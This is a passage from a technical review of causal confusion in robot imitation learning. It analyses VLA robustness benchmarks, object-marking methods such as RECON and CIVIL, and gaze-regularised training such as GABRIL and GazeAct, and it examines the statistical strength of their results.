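| Changed lighting | 94.92 | 96.9 | 88.2 |
| Image noise | 90.19 | 89.7 | 62.7 |
| Reworded instruction | 83.86 | 85.6 | 75.7 |
| Changed layout | 79.08 | 85.7 | 71.8 |
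| Changed camera | 65.67 | 75.4 | 23.4 |
| Changed starting pose | 60.77 | 77.5 | 89.7 |
| All LIBERO-Plus variants | 80.03 | 85.7 | 71.4 |

The policies are nearly equal on standard LIBERO, but their weak points differ. ABot-M0's generalisation gap is under 3 points for backgrounds but 36 points for starting poses, while X-VLA performs well with new starting poses but poorly with new cameras. The system in *ΔWAM* reaches 87.8% overall. Ma and colleagues warn against inferring causes from these numbers, because the categories aren't equally difficult.

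*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Changing the appearance or wording made little difference. When the objects moved or the task changed, policies that had scored above 90% on LIBERO mostly fell to zero or near zero.

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks the same but varies 11 properties of the robot's hardware and setup, such as where the cameras are mounted, how strongly the arm responds to commands and how worn the gripper pads are. Each property is varied at five levels of severity. The eight VLAs tested on all the tasks had an average success rate of 93.2% with the original setup, 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the most severe.

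Benchmarks like these need checking too. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) found that common software for running LIBERO-PRO takes the instruction from a file name that the benchmark doesn't update. A policy can therefore receive the old instruction while the software scores it on the new task. In a re-evaluation of π0.5 that they cite, passing the right instruction raised its success on changed tasks from 4% to 26%. They also ran tests in which LIBERO-PRO's files move the target by up to 35 cm. At the largest distance along one axis, the arm couldn't reach the target in five of the ten tasks. Cui and colleagues avoided this problem by confirming that, in every condition, either a tested policy or a controller that knew about the fault could solve the task.

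### Repeating the trained motion

Many of the failures on LIBERO-PRO look like a robot repeating a motion from training. Zhou and colleagues told VLAs to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle and put nothing in its place, the arm closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed the motion. When they moved an object, the arm still reached for the object's old location.

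Fei and colleagues found that adding unrelated objects did little harm to several policies, but success fell sharply when the target's position changed. Tolerating clutter therefore does not show that a policy attends to the target, because a policy that goes to a memorised spot would tolerate it too. OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well on one group of tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the instruction named a different object in the scene, policies usually still went for the original object.

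These policies seem to follow a familiar motion but still use vision to correct it within a limited range. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero. When only the camera overlooking the scene went dark and the wrist camera kept working, three policies still succeeded 43 to 67% of the time. In Singh and Kanjilal's tests, π0.5 succeeded every time with the target in its original place, 91% of the time when it was 7 cm away, 59.5% at 14 cm and 10.5% at 28 cm.

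If the cup is always at 30 cm in the standard demonstrations, "go to the cup" and "go to 30 cm" fit the data equally well. Telling the robot that only the cup's position matters doesn't rule out the second policy, because a fixed motion uses no features. The demonstrations also have to show the action changing as the cup moves.

An average score can hide the problem. A policy that repeats one motion per task can pass every LIBERO-PRO test that changes only the objects' appearance or the instruction's wording, and those make up two fifths of the full benchmark. Singh and Kanjilal therefore split the scores:

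| Policy | Overall score (%) | Only appearance or wording changed (%) | Objects moved or task changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 52 | 95 | 0 |
| π0 | 44 | 90 | 0 |
| X-VLA | 46 | 88 | 4 |
| π0.5 | 53 | 96 | 11 |
| RageVLA | 72 | 83 | 55 |

OpenVLA and π0.5 have almost the same overall score, although OpenVLA never succeeded when the objects moved or the task changed. The figures for the first four policies come from a public leaderboard and may include the instruction error, which would make their scores in the last column too low. RageVLA, which its developers trained on rearranged scenes, does worse than most of the others on appearance and wording but far better on the rest.

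RageVLA also allows a more direct test, because part of its representation is a readable list of objects and their positions. Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in this list but left the camera images unchanged. In LIBERO's original layouts, where a memorised motion would have worked, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. This shows that the policy acts on those positions, which a good recovery score could not establish.

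### Failures that better features could fix

A better choice of features could plausibly fix some of these failures. If a robot grasps a decoy of the right colour or takes its task from the camera angle, it is using information that the person ignored. The same can be true of the arm's position readings. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) describes policies that relied on these readings so heavily that they overfitted to the trained motions. With policies that used only cameras, average success on real robots rose from 0% to 85% when the height changed and from 6% to 64% when objects were moved sideways. These policies needed wide-angle wrist cameras that showed everything relevant to the task, so an input can be left out only if the remaining ones contain enough information.

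Some policies do not depend on those readings. When Cui and colleagues added noise to the arm position that the VLAs received, average success stayed at 93%. It is therefore worth testing which inputs a policy uses before removing any.

Failures under a new camera viewpoint are often geometric. Telling the robot that the cup matters doesn't teach its encoder to locate the cup from a new angle. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) reports that rescaling and shifting a VLA's visual features, with only about 4,000 trainable parameters, raised success under new viewpoints from 48.5% to 87.1%. The features apparently still contained most of the information the policy needed, but in a form its action component hadn't been trained to use.

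The way a policy expresses its actions also affects how well it handles changed conditions, and improving it doesn't require a new account of what people attend to. In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the part of a VLA that outputs movements, so that it first chose a set of axes suited to the current motion. On LIBERO-Plus, their policy reached 69.7% with changed cameras and 66.0% with changed starting poses, compared with 66.4% and 50.3% for the best of eight earlier policies in each category.

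Features are even less likely to help with hardware faults that don't show up in the images. If the arm carries out every command in a slightly rotated direction, the robot can represent the cup perfectly and still reach to one side. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version trained further on LIBERO-Plus's changes. The extra training raised success with a moved camera from 59.0% to 78.7%, but the two versions did about equally well with rotated commands, at 67.3% and 66.3%. The rotation barely lowered X-VLA's success. X-VLA outputs the pose the arm should reach instead of the next small step, which probably lets it keep correcting the error.

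A policy can also represent the right feature without acting on it. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) reports that an object's mass could be recovered from the representations of seven policies. Yet when the experimenters made an object heavier and signalled this in words or images, the policies did not adjust their lifting commands. The paper suggests the demonstrations are a likely reason, because they mainly record whether a task succeeded rather than whether the robot handled the object with suitable care.

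## Marking the objects that matter

The most direct way to tell a robot which objects matter is to attach trackers to them. For example, a teacher tags a cup, demonstrates the task and removes the tag. The recordings contain both the camera images and the cup's position, so an algorithm can train the encoder to infer the position from the images. A record of where the teacher looked can also point to the relevant part of a scene, but a tag measures the object's position.

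### Beacons in RECON

*RECON* (Ramirez Sanchez, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2024) used small radio beacons based on the same technology as Apple's AirTags. A beacon reports its position or, with less equipment, only a distance. It keeps working when something hides it from the camera.

Their algorithm trains the usual encoder, $\phi = f(x, y)$, and policy, $\pi(u \mid x, \phi)$, where $x$ is the arm state, $y$ the image and $u$ the action. A third network, $m$, learns alongside them and tries to recover the beacon's reading $b$ from $\phi$ alone. Training minimises

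$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(u \mid x, \phi) + \log m(b \mid \phi)\big].$$

The first term is low when the policy assigns a high probability to what the teacher did, and the second is low when the features contain enough information to recover the reading. After training, the engineers can discard $m$ and the beacons, because the encoder and the policy need only the camera and the arm state.

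The second term roughly corresponds to the recovery error in Bobu and colleagues' definition of alignment. But nothing in the loss removes irrelevant content. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues deliberately give $\phi$ more numbers than $b$ because the teacher's beacons may not cover everything relevant, but the extra numbers can just as easily hold something irrelevant, such as the position of a bowl.

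The researchers ran three simulations. In one, the robot had to reach the middle of three objects on a line. In another, in the Robosuite simulator, an arm had to move the right-most of four objects to a second bin. The objects stay still until the robot grasps one, so a whole demonstration repeats the same beacon reading. To add variety, the researchers also tried "play data", which are extra scenes with an observation and a beacon reading but no action. In the line task, position beacons beat ordinary imitation with or without play data, while distance beacons helped only with play data. In Robosuite, where the researchers measured error in predicted actions rather than success at the task, only position beacons combined with play data beat ordinary imitation.

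The remaining simulation tested beacons that were incomplete, misplaced or noisy. The robot had to move away from a red object as several objects circled, and it learned from ten demonstrations. Placing the beacon on the red object worked best. A beacon that gave only one of the red object's two coordinates, or that sat on a neighbouring object, still worked better than no beacon. A beacon that jumped to a random object before each demonstration was worse than none, and so was a correctly placed one with very noisy readings. The random placement was a control, and its result shows that the benefit depended on what the beacon measured.

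The result for the neighbouring object is less reassuring than it looks, because a neighbour's position indicates where the red object is only while the two stay in the same position relative to each other. Similarly, a beacon on the bowl would help with the coffee task only until someone put the bowl in the dishwasher.

Finally, the researchers taught a real robot arm to drop a piece of toast on a blue plate, with a red bowl elsewhere on the table. An expert took 16.6 seconds per demonstration and 2.3 seconds to attach a beacon. For play data, the expert left the beacon by the plate and moved the bowl around for four seconds, which produced 40 labelled images. After four demonstrations, the policy trained without beacons depended on the positions of both the plate and the bowl, and failed when the bowl moved. The policy trained with beacons and play data placed the toast accurately after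 about 75 seconds of teaching. Ordinary imitation needed more than six demonstrations, or about 100 seconds, to do similarly well.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary imitation. The six demonstrations covered only three arrangements of plate and bowl, and the plate had two possible positions, so with the plate in one of those positions, the robot saw the bowl in only one place. The expert could have moved the bowl before every demonstration with almost no extra effort. Some of the 25 seconds saved may therefore come from moving the bowl during play rather than from tracking the plate.

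### Markers and speech in CIVIL

CIVIL, a later method from the same laboratory, replaces the beacons with printed markers and adds speech. Before demonstrating, the teacher sticks small patterned markers on the relevant objects, and software calculates each marker's position and orientation from the camera image. While steering the arm, the teacher names what matters, for example saying "look at the light on the coffee machine". Speech can convey features that a position can't, such as whether a light is on. Each recorded moment consists of $(x, y, u, b, l)$, where $b$ is the marker readings and $l$ is the words.

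The software next paints over the markers in the images, since an encoder could otherwise learn to rely on markers that won't be there later. A segmentation model finds the objects that the teacher named or tagged and draws a box around each. The software then turns every pixel outside the boxes black to produce a masked image $y'$. In the coffee task, $y'$ shows the cup and the coffee machine but not the bowl, unless the bowl overlaps a box.

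An encoder $f_\psi$ then computes two groups of features from the masked image, $\phi = [\phi_{\text{explicit}}, \phi_{\text{implicit}}]$. The explicit features have to match the marker readings:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{explicit}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log m(b \mid \phi_{\text{explicit}})\big].$$

Dai and colleagues are stricter here than their predecessors. They want the explicit features to contain only the marker data, so they use exactly as many features as there are numbers in $b$ and require $m$ to be reversible. In their experiments, $m$ returns its input unchanged, so the encoder has to output the markers' coordinates directly.

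The implicit features have no labels. The encoder and policy learn them by reproducing the teacher's actions from the masked images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(u \mid x, f_\psi(x, y'))\big].$$

The encoder can learn any useful feature inside the boxes, such as the colour of the light. Training minimises the sum of these two losses.

This leaves a robot that can act only on masked images. To remove that dependence, the engineers freeze the encoder and the policy and train another encoder, $c$, to compute the same features from the full images:

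$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}} = \sum \left\| f_\psi(x, y') - c(x, y) \right\|^2.$$

Once $c$ has learned this, the robot works without markers, speech or a segmentation model.

Unfortunately, this last step can make the representation depend on the bowl again. The encoder $c$ receives the whole counter as input, so if the bowl is beside the cup in every image, $c$ can match the target features perfectly by inferring the cup's position from the bowl's. Dai and colleagues expect $c$ to concentrate on the regions the teacher pointed out, but $\mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}}$ can't enforce this unless there are images in which the bowl's position doesn't reveal the cup's.

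CIVIL's play data can supply such images. As in RECON, play data are extra scenes with marker readings and object names but no demonstrated actions. The engineers use them only to train $c$, with both the explicit and the causal loss. Play data are optional in CIVIL, but they matter a great deal for the argument that it prevents causal confusion.

### Simulated tests

Dai and colleagues tested CIVIL on three tasks in CALVIN, a simulated workbench with an arm, coloured blocks, a drawer, a sliding door and a light bulb:

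- **Picking:** grasp a red block and lift it. In the demonstrations the block was always on the left or right of the table, but in the tests it could be anywhere.
- **Sliding:** open the drawer if the bulb is on, and move the door if it is off.
- **Stacking:** put the red block on a blue block if the bulb is on, and on a pink one if it is off.

They compared it with five other ways of learning from the same demonstrations. Besides behaviour cloning, these included BYOL, which learns general visual features by matching altered versions of the same image. CLIP is a network pretrained on pairs of images and captions. VIOLA cuts out the objects in a scene and must learn which ones matter, while Task-VIOLA works with objects that a person has selected. The methods received very different information:

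| Method | Information about objects | Play data |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | None described |
| BYOL | None | Images only |
| CLIP | Language prompts | None described |
| VIOLA | True boxes for five objects, including the relevant one | None described |
| Task-VIOLA | Cut-outs of the relevant objects | None described |
| CIVIL | Boxes and exact poses of the relevant objects, in training only | Images, boxes and poses |

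The datasets ranged from 10 to 120 demonstrations for Picking and Stacking, and from 10 to 40 for Sliding. The researchers trained each method ten times on each dataset size and tested every resulting policy in 100 random scenes, far more than is practical in most studies with physical robots.

CIVIL clearly outperformed the other methods on Picking and Stacking. With 120 demonstrations of Picking, the others succeeded more than half the time when the block was on the left or right but less than 20% of the time when it was in the middle, a generalisation gap of over 30 points. CIVIL succeeded more than 80% of the time at the sides and almost always in the middle, so it had little or no gap.

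CIVIL learned the Sliding task from 40 demonstrations and did significantly better than BYOL, CLIP, VIOLA and Task-VIOLA. Plain cloning did surprisingly well, and Dai and colleagues do not list a significant difference between it and CIVIL. They suspect that cloning benefited from a shorter representation, since VIOLA and Task-VIOLA describe each camera image with an additional set of features for the objects.

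### Was the middle of the table really unseen?

In the Picking task, CIVIL received as many play scenes as demonstrations. Dai and colleagues call these scenes "randomly initialized" and mention no rule keeping the block out of the middle. They also describe play data in general as coming from outside the initial demonstrations. So CIVIL's final encoder had very probably been trained on images of the block in the middle, each labelled with its exact pose. The motion was new in the test, because nobody had demonstrated picking the block up from there.

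CIVIL's policy still had to compute that motion, but from a handful of numbers, and the middle lies between positions it was trained on. The other methods first had to locate the block in a part of the image where it had never appeared during the demonstrations. The researchers trained BYOL's encoder on the play images, but without poses, and froze it before training the policy.

The Picking result is also weak evidence about spurious cues, because the irrelevant objects stood in random places during training and none of them regularly accompanied the red block. The failures in the middle look more like those of the benchmark policies that reach for a memorised spot than those of the robot that follows the bowl.

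Testing CIVIL without play data would help show where the improvement came from. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues ran the equivalent test on RECON, and its advantage in Robosuite disappeared. Another useful test would be ordinary cloning with an encoder trained on the same labelled play scenes, but without masks or speech. If that did as well as CIVIL, the labelled positions would explain the result and the masks would be unnecessary. Sliding, the one CALVIN task without play data, can't show where the improvement came from, because its drawer, door and bulb never change places and the robot has nothing to locate.

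Using play data is legitimate, and the ease of collecting it is a real advantage of tags. A person can carry a tagged cup around a counter and collect ten labelled images a second without demonstrating anything. But a robot that performs better with these position labels hasn't necessarily improved because it learned why the person acted.

### Four tasks on a real arm

The tests on a physical arm did include spurious cues, which the researchers built into the demonstrations:

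| Task | What the robot should do | Spurious cue in training | Demonstrations | Test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Stir vegetables or scoop meat | A tomato can always present with vegetables, a sauce bottle with meat | 20 | 40 |
| Pressing | Press a red button | A yellow cup always behind the button | 10 | 9 |
| Picking | Pick up a cup | A bowl always in front of the cup | 20 | 16 |
| Pulling | Pull a bowl to the centre | An eggplant always in the bowl, a carrot always in front of it | 20 | 24 |

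At test time, Dai and colleagues placed the irrelevant objects randomly. They call a scene "seen" if the target is in a region where it appeared at least once in training, and "unseen" if the region is new. Even the seen scenes therefore break the correlation with the spurious cue, so all the tests are unseen variations in the usual sense. Comparing the two kinds of scene measures how well a policy handles new target positions, but not how much the yellow cup misled it, because there is no familiar condition with the cup still behind the button. In Cooking, the pan never moved, so every scene counts as seen.

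CIVIL had the highest success rate in all four tasks and did particularly well in new regions. Its success rate was highest in Cooking, the easiest task, and lowest in Pulling, the hardest. The other two methods were Task-VIOLA and FiLM, which uses the instruction to rescale and shift the robot's visual features. To the researchers' surprise, FiLM did considerably better than Task-VIOLA, which succeeded less than 15% of the time across all the tasks even though a person had specified which objects mattered.

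Task-VIOLA did poorly mostly for engineering reasons. It needs a segmentation model while the robot is working, and that model often lost track of the object as the gripper reached it. In the Pulling task, for instance, the bounding box sometimes missed the bowl. Task-VIOLA also receives features of the whole image and has to learn to ignore most of them from only 20 demonstrations. CIVIL avoids the segmentation problem because it uses masks only before the robot starts work. Its better result shows that this design is sensible, but doesn't show that markers and speech are better than the same effort spent on varied demonstrations.

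The researchers left out a comparison with plain cloning, which would have been more useful here. They also don't state how much play data, if any, CIVIL received in these tasks, or whether the play scenes separated the target from the spurious cue. Precision is limited too, because they repeated training and testing three times, which gives 27 trials per method for Pressing. Even if the trials were all independent, two methods with success rates near 50% would have to differ by about 27 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

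### Ten people teaching

Marking objects takes time, and Dai and colleagues accounted for this in a study where ten university students taught a robot to pick up a cup and put it under a coffee machine. Each student had five minutes to teach with markers and speech and another five to teach by demonstration alone, and half started with each method. The five minutes included the time spent attaching markers and collecting any play data. Students gave about 9 demonstrations with markers and speech and 11 without.

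The researchers then pooled the data and sampled about seven minutes of it for each method, which gave 13 demonstrations for CIVIL and 15 for cloning. CIVIL's policies brought the cup to the machine in over 77% of trials, compared with about 40% for the cloned policies. This is the fairest comparison in the work because both methods had the same teaching time.

The 37-point difference is also uncertain. Each method had three training runs and was tested on nine scenes, so the percentages correspond to 21 and 11 successes out of 27. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 13 to 61 points. But every run used the same nine scenes. In the extreme case where a scene always turned out the same way for a given method, there would be only nine independent results per method, and the interval would run from −5 to 79 points.

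Only three of the nine scenes had the coffee machine in a new position. In the other six, it was near one of the two places where it had stood during training. With 9 trials in new positions and 18 in familiar ones, the standard error of the change in the generalisation gap is about 29 points when success rates are near 50%. The gap would have to shrink by about 57 points before anyone could rule out chance, so the study doesn't show whether marking narrowed it.

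CIVIL failed to pick up the cup in 4 trials (15%) and cloning in 13 (48%). That difference of nine accounts for nearly all of CIVIL's ten extra successes, so most of the benefit arose before the machine's position mattered. The cup always started in the same place, and the other objects on the table were placed at random in training as well as in testing. Dai and colleagues credit the marker readings with making the robot more precise, which explains these results better than overcoming causal confusion does.

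Because the study pooled the data, it also doesn't show how many of the ten people would have ended up with a better robot. Eight had interacted with robots before, which may have helped them guess what to mark. The participants' ratings for how intuitive the method was and how smoothly it fitted into teaching were significantly above the neutral midpoint. But comparing ratings with the midpoint doesn't test the study's hypothesis that the method would be just as easy as giving plain demonstrations.

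### How marking goes wrong

Forgetting a relevant object is the most serious mistake, because the mask deletes it. Suppose the teacher of the Sliding task never mentions the light bulb. Two masked images can then look the same even though the drawer is the right choice in one and the door in the other, so no number of demonstrations can teach the policy which to choose. The encoder for full images doesn't recover this information, because it learns to reproduce features that lack the bulb.

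The opposite error is to tag an irrelevant object. If the teacher puts a marker on the bowl, the bowl's position becomes an explicit feature, and the policy gets the spurious cue in a cleaner form than the raw image provides. Dai and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error and suggest that the robot could remind or question the teacher. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu develop a related idea for reward learning. Their robot detects features that the demonstrations leave underspecified and asks for an explanation.

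Masks can also fail when the teacher makes no mistakes. In the Pulling task, the eggplant lies in the bowl, so any box around the bowl also contains the eggplant. Masking can't remove the eggplant as a cue, so only the marker's readings or more scenes can help. The segmentation model can also miss an object or box the wrong one. The user study made segmentation easier by matching people's words to a list of every object on the table, so that "black Keurig" became "black coffee maker", but an ordinary kitchen has no such list.

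The camera didn't detect the markers in every frame of the real demonstrations, so some images had no pose labels. If the software leaves a smudge when it paints a marker out, an encoder could learn to detect the smudge. A person can at least inspect the masks and repaired images before training, whereas errors that occur while the robot is moving are harder to check.

Teachers sometimes rely on cues that no one would think to name as objects. For example, a teacher might judge the gripper's height by its shadow on the counter. The shadow lies outside the boxes, so it is hidden from the policy, which might instead tie the teacher's movements to something still visible.

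Marking objects also doesn't change what the robot knows about its own movements. CIVIL's policy receives recent arm states along with the features, so it could still learn to continue whatever motion it has begun. Guo and colleagues observe that each form of causal confusion has so far needed its own remedy, apart from the burdensome option of repeatedly asking the expert what to do. They also observe that nobody has shown that a remedy for one form works on another. Markers address misleading objects, and there is no reason to expect them to stop a policy from copying its last action.

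A marker helps only during training. If a box hides the cup when the robot is working alone, even a perfectly aligned encoder can't detect it. *Prepare Before You Act* (Dai, Keyser and Losey, 2025) addresses this by having the robot tidy up first. A network trained on videos of people rearranging objects scores how ready the scene is. If it isn't ready, another network predicts how a person would move things, and the robot makes a similar movement and checks again. The usual policy takes over once the scene resembles its training data. However, tidying has to uncover what the robot needs. Pushing the cup to one fixed spot behind the box would make the scenes more uniform but leave the cup hidden.

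## Recording where the demonstrator looks

Marking objects works only if the teacher knows what to mark and remembers to mark it. An eye tracker avoids both problems by recording where the teacher looks during the task. People mostly look at what they need, such as the cup as they reach for it and then the coffee machine. They would look there anyway, so recording their gaze takes little extra effort and may capture cues they would never think to mark.

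### From eye movements to a training signal

An eye tracker produces a stream of points on an image. The eyes rest on one spot for a moment, which psychologists call a fixation, and then jump to another. Researchers turn these points into a heat map by placing a blurred spot on each one. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, calculate the map for image $i$ from the gaze points $p$ shortly before and after it:

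$$\bar g_i = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} \alpha^{|j|}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(p_{i+j},\; \gamma^2\beta^{-2|j|} I\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell-shaped spot and $j$ counts frames from the current one. Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are below 1, gaze points further away in time get fainter and wider spots. The map includes past points because people remember what they have just seen, and future points because the eyes often reach an object before it becomes important. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 gives $g_i$.

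The spots are wide. For Atari games, $\gamma$ is 15 pixels in an image 84 pixels across, so a point 15 pixels from a steady fixation still gets about 60% of the maximum value. If a bowl were that close to the cup, the map would highlight both.

GABRIL's encoder is a convolutional network, whose last layer is a grid of activations with many channels. A fixed calculation $q$ takes their absolute values, averages them over the channels, applies a softmax (which turns them into positive shares that sum to 1) and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The result, $q(\phi)$, shows where in the image the encoder is most active. Training minimises

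$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} + \frac{\lambda}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\| q(\phi_i) - g_i \right\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$ is the behaviour cloning loss, $N$ is the number of images, $M$ is the number of pixels in a map, and $\lambda$ sets how much gaze counts. The second term pulls the encoder's activity towards the places where the person looked. The trained policy needs only the camera images, so nobody has to wear or install an eye tracker when the robot is working.

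VLAs divide each image into patches and calculate attention weights, which determine how strongly the model draws on each patch. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, convert the heat map into shares $G_j$ that sum to 1 over the patches. They compare these with the attention $S_j$ that the instruction gives to each patch, and add this term to the usual loss:

$$\lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, S) = \lambda \sum_j G_j \ln\frac{G_j}{S_j}.$$

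The term is large when the person looked at a patch that gets almost no attention weight from the model. Since the weights sum to 1, putting more weight on the cup leaves less for everything else.

Neither loss guarantees that the policy acts on what the person looked at. In the VLA π0, the part that outputs actions has its own attention to the image patches, and the gaze loss does not act directly on that attention. In a convolutional network, each activation in the last layer depends on a wide area of the image, so the bowl can still affect activations at the cup's location.

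### GABRIL's invariance proposition

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that gaze can make a policy immune to spurious cues under two conditions. Let $s$ be the factors that should determine the action and $t$ everything else in the scene. The first condition is that gaze does not respond to $t$:

$$P(g \mid \text{do}(s,t)) = P(g \mid \text{do}(s,t')) \quad \text{for all } s, t, t'.$$

The notation $\text{do}(s,t)$ means that someone sets these factors instead of observing them. The other condition is that $q$ reproduces the gaze map exactly, $g = q(\phi)$, and is invertible, so that $\phi = q^{-1}(g)$. The policy computes its action from $\phi$, so the action depends on the image only through the gaze map. Changing $t$ doesn't change the distribution of gaze maps, so it doesn't change the distribution of actions either.

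Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that neither condition holds in practice. Even experts look at distractions. The team told participants to look only at the monitor and discarded every episode in which a participant got distracted, which would be hard to do in a working kitchen.

An invertible $q$ would also be undesirable, because the representation would contain nothing except where the person looked. Suppose someone checks the light on a coffee machine before deciding what to do. They look at the same place whether the light is on or off, so both cases give the same map, and the policy would have to treat them alike. The real $q$ averages over all the channels and is far from invertible, so the representation can keep the state of the light, but it can also keep spurious information. The proof no longer applies, so the case for GABRIL depends on its experiments.

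### Fifteen games and a driving simulator

The team recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. For each game, they trained every method eight times and tested each resulting policy in 100 runs. GABRIL scored on average 13.0% higher than behaviour cloning. When the researchers displayed the player's previous action on the screen, as de Haan's team had done, the average gain was 27.1%. A few games with very large gains raise these averages, and the medians are lower, at 8.8% and 21.5%. GABRIL beat behaviour cloning in 12 of the 15 normal games and in 14 of the 15 games with the previous action displayed.

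The bigger gain with the planted cue is consistent with gaze reducing causal confusion. But averaged over the games, the cue still lowered GABRIL's score by about 22%, compared with about 30% for cloning, so most of the damage remained. OREO, which hides random objects during training and uses no gaze, also gained 13.0% in the normal games, but only 11.3% with the cue. Combining it with GABRIL gave gains of 21.9% and 29.3%, so gaze adds a benefit beyond that of hiding objects.

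The planted cue is also easy to exclude using gaze, since players have no reason to look at it. A policy may instead infer the previous action from motion between frames. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say GABRIL is not designed to prevent this.

For a more realistic test, they used the driving simulator CARLA. They chose ten tasks that seemed especially prone to causal confusion and recorded 20 demonstrations of each. GABRIL improved on cloning by 8.2% on routes seen in training and 8.5% on unseen ones, which had different weather and lighting. These figures appear to be points on a 0-to-100 driving score. The two gains are almost equal, so the generalisation gap hardly changed. The team trained only one policy per method, so some of the difference could come from a lucky training run.

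Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, used the same recordings but replaced the gaze maps with maps from a vision-language model, which picked out the objects that seemed relevant. Gong and colleagues report these driving scores:

| Method | Seen routes | Unseen routes | Seen routes, planted cue | Unseen routes, planted cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 47.8 | 12.2 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
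| GABRIL (human gaze) | 55.2 | 19.9 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| AutoFocus-IL (maps from a model) | 62.4 | 30.2 | 44.7 | 26.8 |

Without the planted cue, the gap between seen and unseen routes was 35.6 points for cloning and 35.3 for GABRIL. The model's maps did better than human gaze in every column, but the source of the maps may not fully explain the difference, because AutoFocus-IL also uses a different loss, which only penalises activity outside the map. Each score also comes from just 20 drives. AGIL, another method that uses human gaze, reached 28.7 on the ordinary unseen routes, close to AutoFocus-IL. The results do suggest that this kind of improvement doesn't require recording where the driver looks.

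### Eighteen tasks on a real robot

GazeAct is the largest test of gaze on a physical robot covered here. Twenty people each demonstrated 40 tasks 15 times by teleoperating a two-armed robot, for a total of 12,000 demonstrations. They watched the robot's camera feed on a screen with a built-in eye tracker, so each gaze point was already a position in the robot's image.

The operators saw one of three camera views at a time, but the policy receives all three. Software estimated where each gaze point would fall in the other two views, using the measured depth and visual details that matched between the images. In a check of 300 frames, the estimates were off by 1.36 patches on average. Estimation failed for 29% of gaze points in the right wrist camera and 21% in the left, sometimes because something blocked the view. In those cases, the software used the centre of the image as the gaze point.

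Pani and colleagues trained π0.5 with and without the gaze loss and tested each policy in 100 trials on each of 18 tasks. Half of the trials were standard. The other half were robustness trials, in which they moved the objects, changed the appearance of things nearby or added unfamiliar distractors.

| Policy | Standard trials | Robustness trials | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without gaze | 55.8% (502 of 900) | 40.3% (363 of 900) | 15.4 points |
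| With gaze | 66.8% (601 of 900) | 50.3% (453 of 900) | 16.4 points |

Overall success rose by 10.5 points, far more than chance would produce in 1,800 trials per method. The policy with gaze did better on every task, and success in changed scenes rose by 10 points.

However, the generalisation gap widened by 1.0 point. If all the trials were independent, the 95% interval would run from 5.4 points narrower to 7.4 points wider. But the change in the gap had a standard deviation of only about 5 points across tasks, whereas independent trials would give about 13. One possible reason is that both policies faced the same scenes. An interval based on the differences between tasks runs from 1.6 points narrower to 3.6 points wider. Neither interval accounts for variation between training runs.

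A large reduction in the gap is therefore unlikely. Gaze improved the policy overall, perhaps by helping it locate objects precisely, but the experiment doesn't show that the policy relied less on spurious cues. The robustness trials also mix several kinds of change, and nobody paired a particular cue with the right action during training and then separated the two in testing.

### Real, predicted and meaningless gaze

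On six of the tasks, Pani and colleagues replaced the recorded gaze with other targets and left the loss unchanged:

| Target for the model's attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| No gaze loss | 59.5% |
| All patches equally | 49.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Gaze predicted by a network | 67.2% |
| Recorded human gaze | 73.5% |

Spreading attention evenly hurt performance, and directing it to the centre was no better than having no gaze loss. The location of the targets therefore mattered in GazeAct, unlike in the work of Shrestha and colleagues, whose models for answering questions about images improved just as much when trained to look at random regions. An even better control would be real heat maps from the wrong demonstrations, which are as concentrated as human gaze but point to the wrong places. The result for central targets also suggests that GazeAct's fallback for the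 wrist cameras is poor, and that better transfer between views could increase the benefit.

Predicted gaze added 7.7 points and recorded gaze added 14.0, so prediction gave about half of the benefit. The 6.3-point difference has a 95% interval of about 1 to 12 points if the trials were independent. Recorded gaze helped more on these six tasks than on the other twelve, where it added about 9 points.

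The predictor still depends on people, because its developers trained it on human eye movements, but these were recorded once, for other activities, and the new task needs no eye tracker. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, used the same predictor on a group of simulated LIBERO tasks and raised success from 85.9% to 95.5%. A predictor better suited to how people scan still pictures gave 86.3%, and uniform targets gave 57.1%. Gaze predictions apparently have to reflect what people look at while handling objects, not just what generally catches the eye.

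Pani and Yang also tested their policies with changed lighting. Across three groups of tasks, success fell by an average of 6.6 points without gaze and 4.6 points with it. The difference is small, but changed lighting is not a spurious cue like the bowl.

### How strongly to follow gaze

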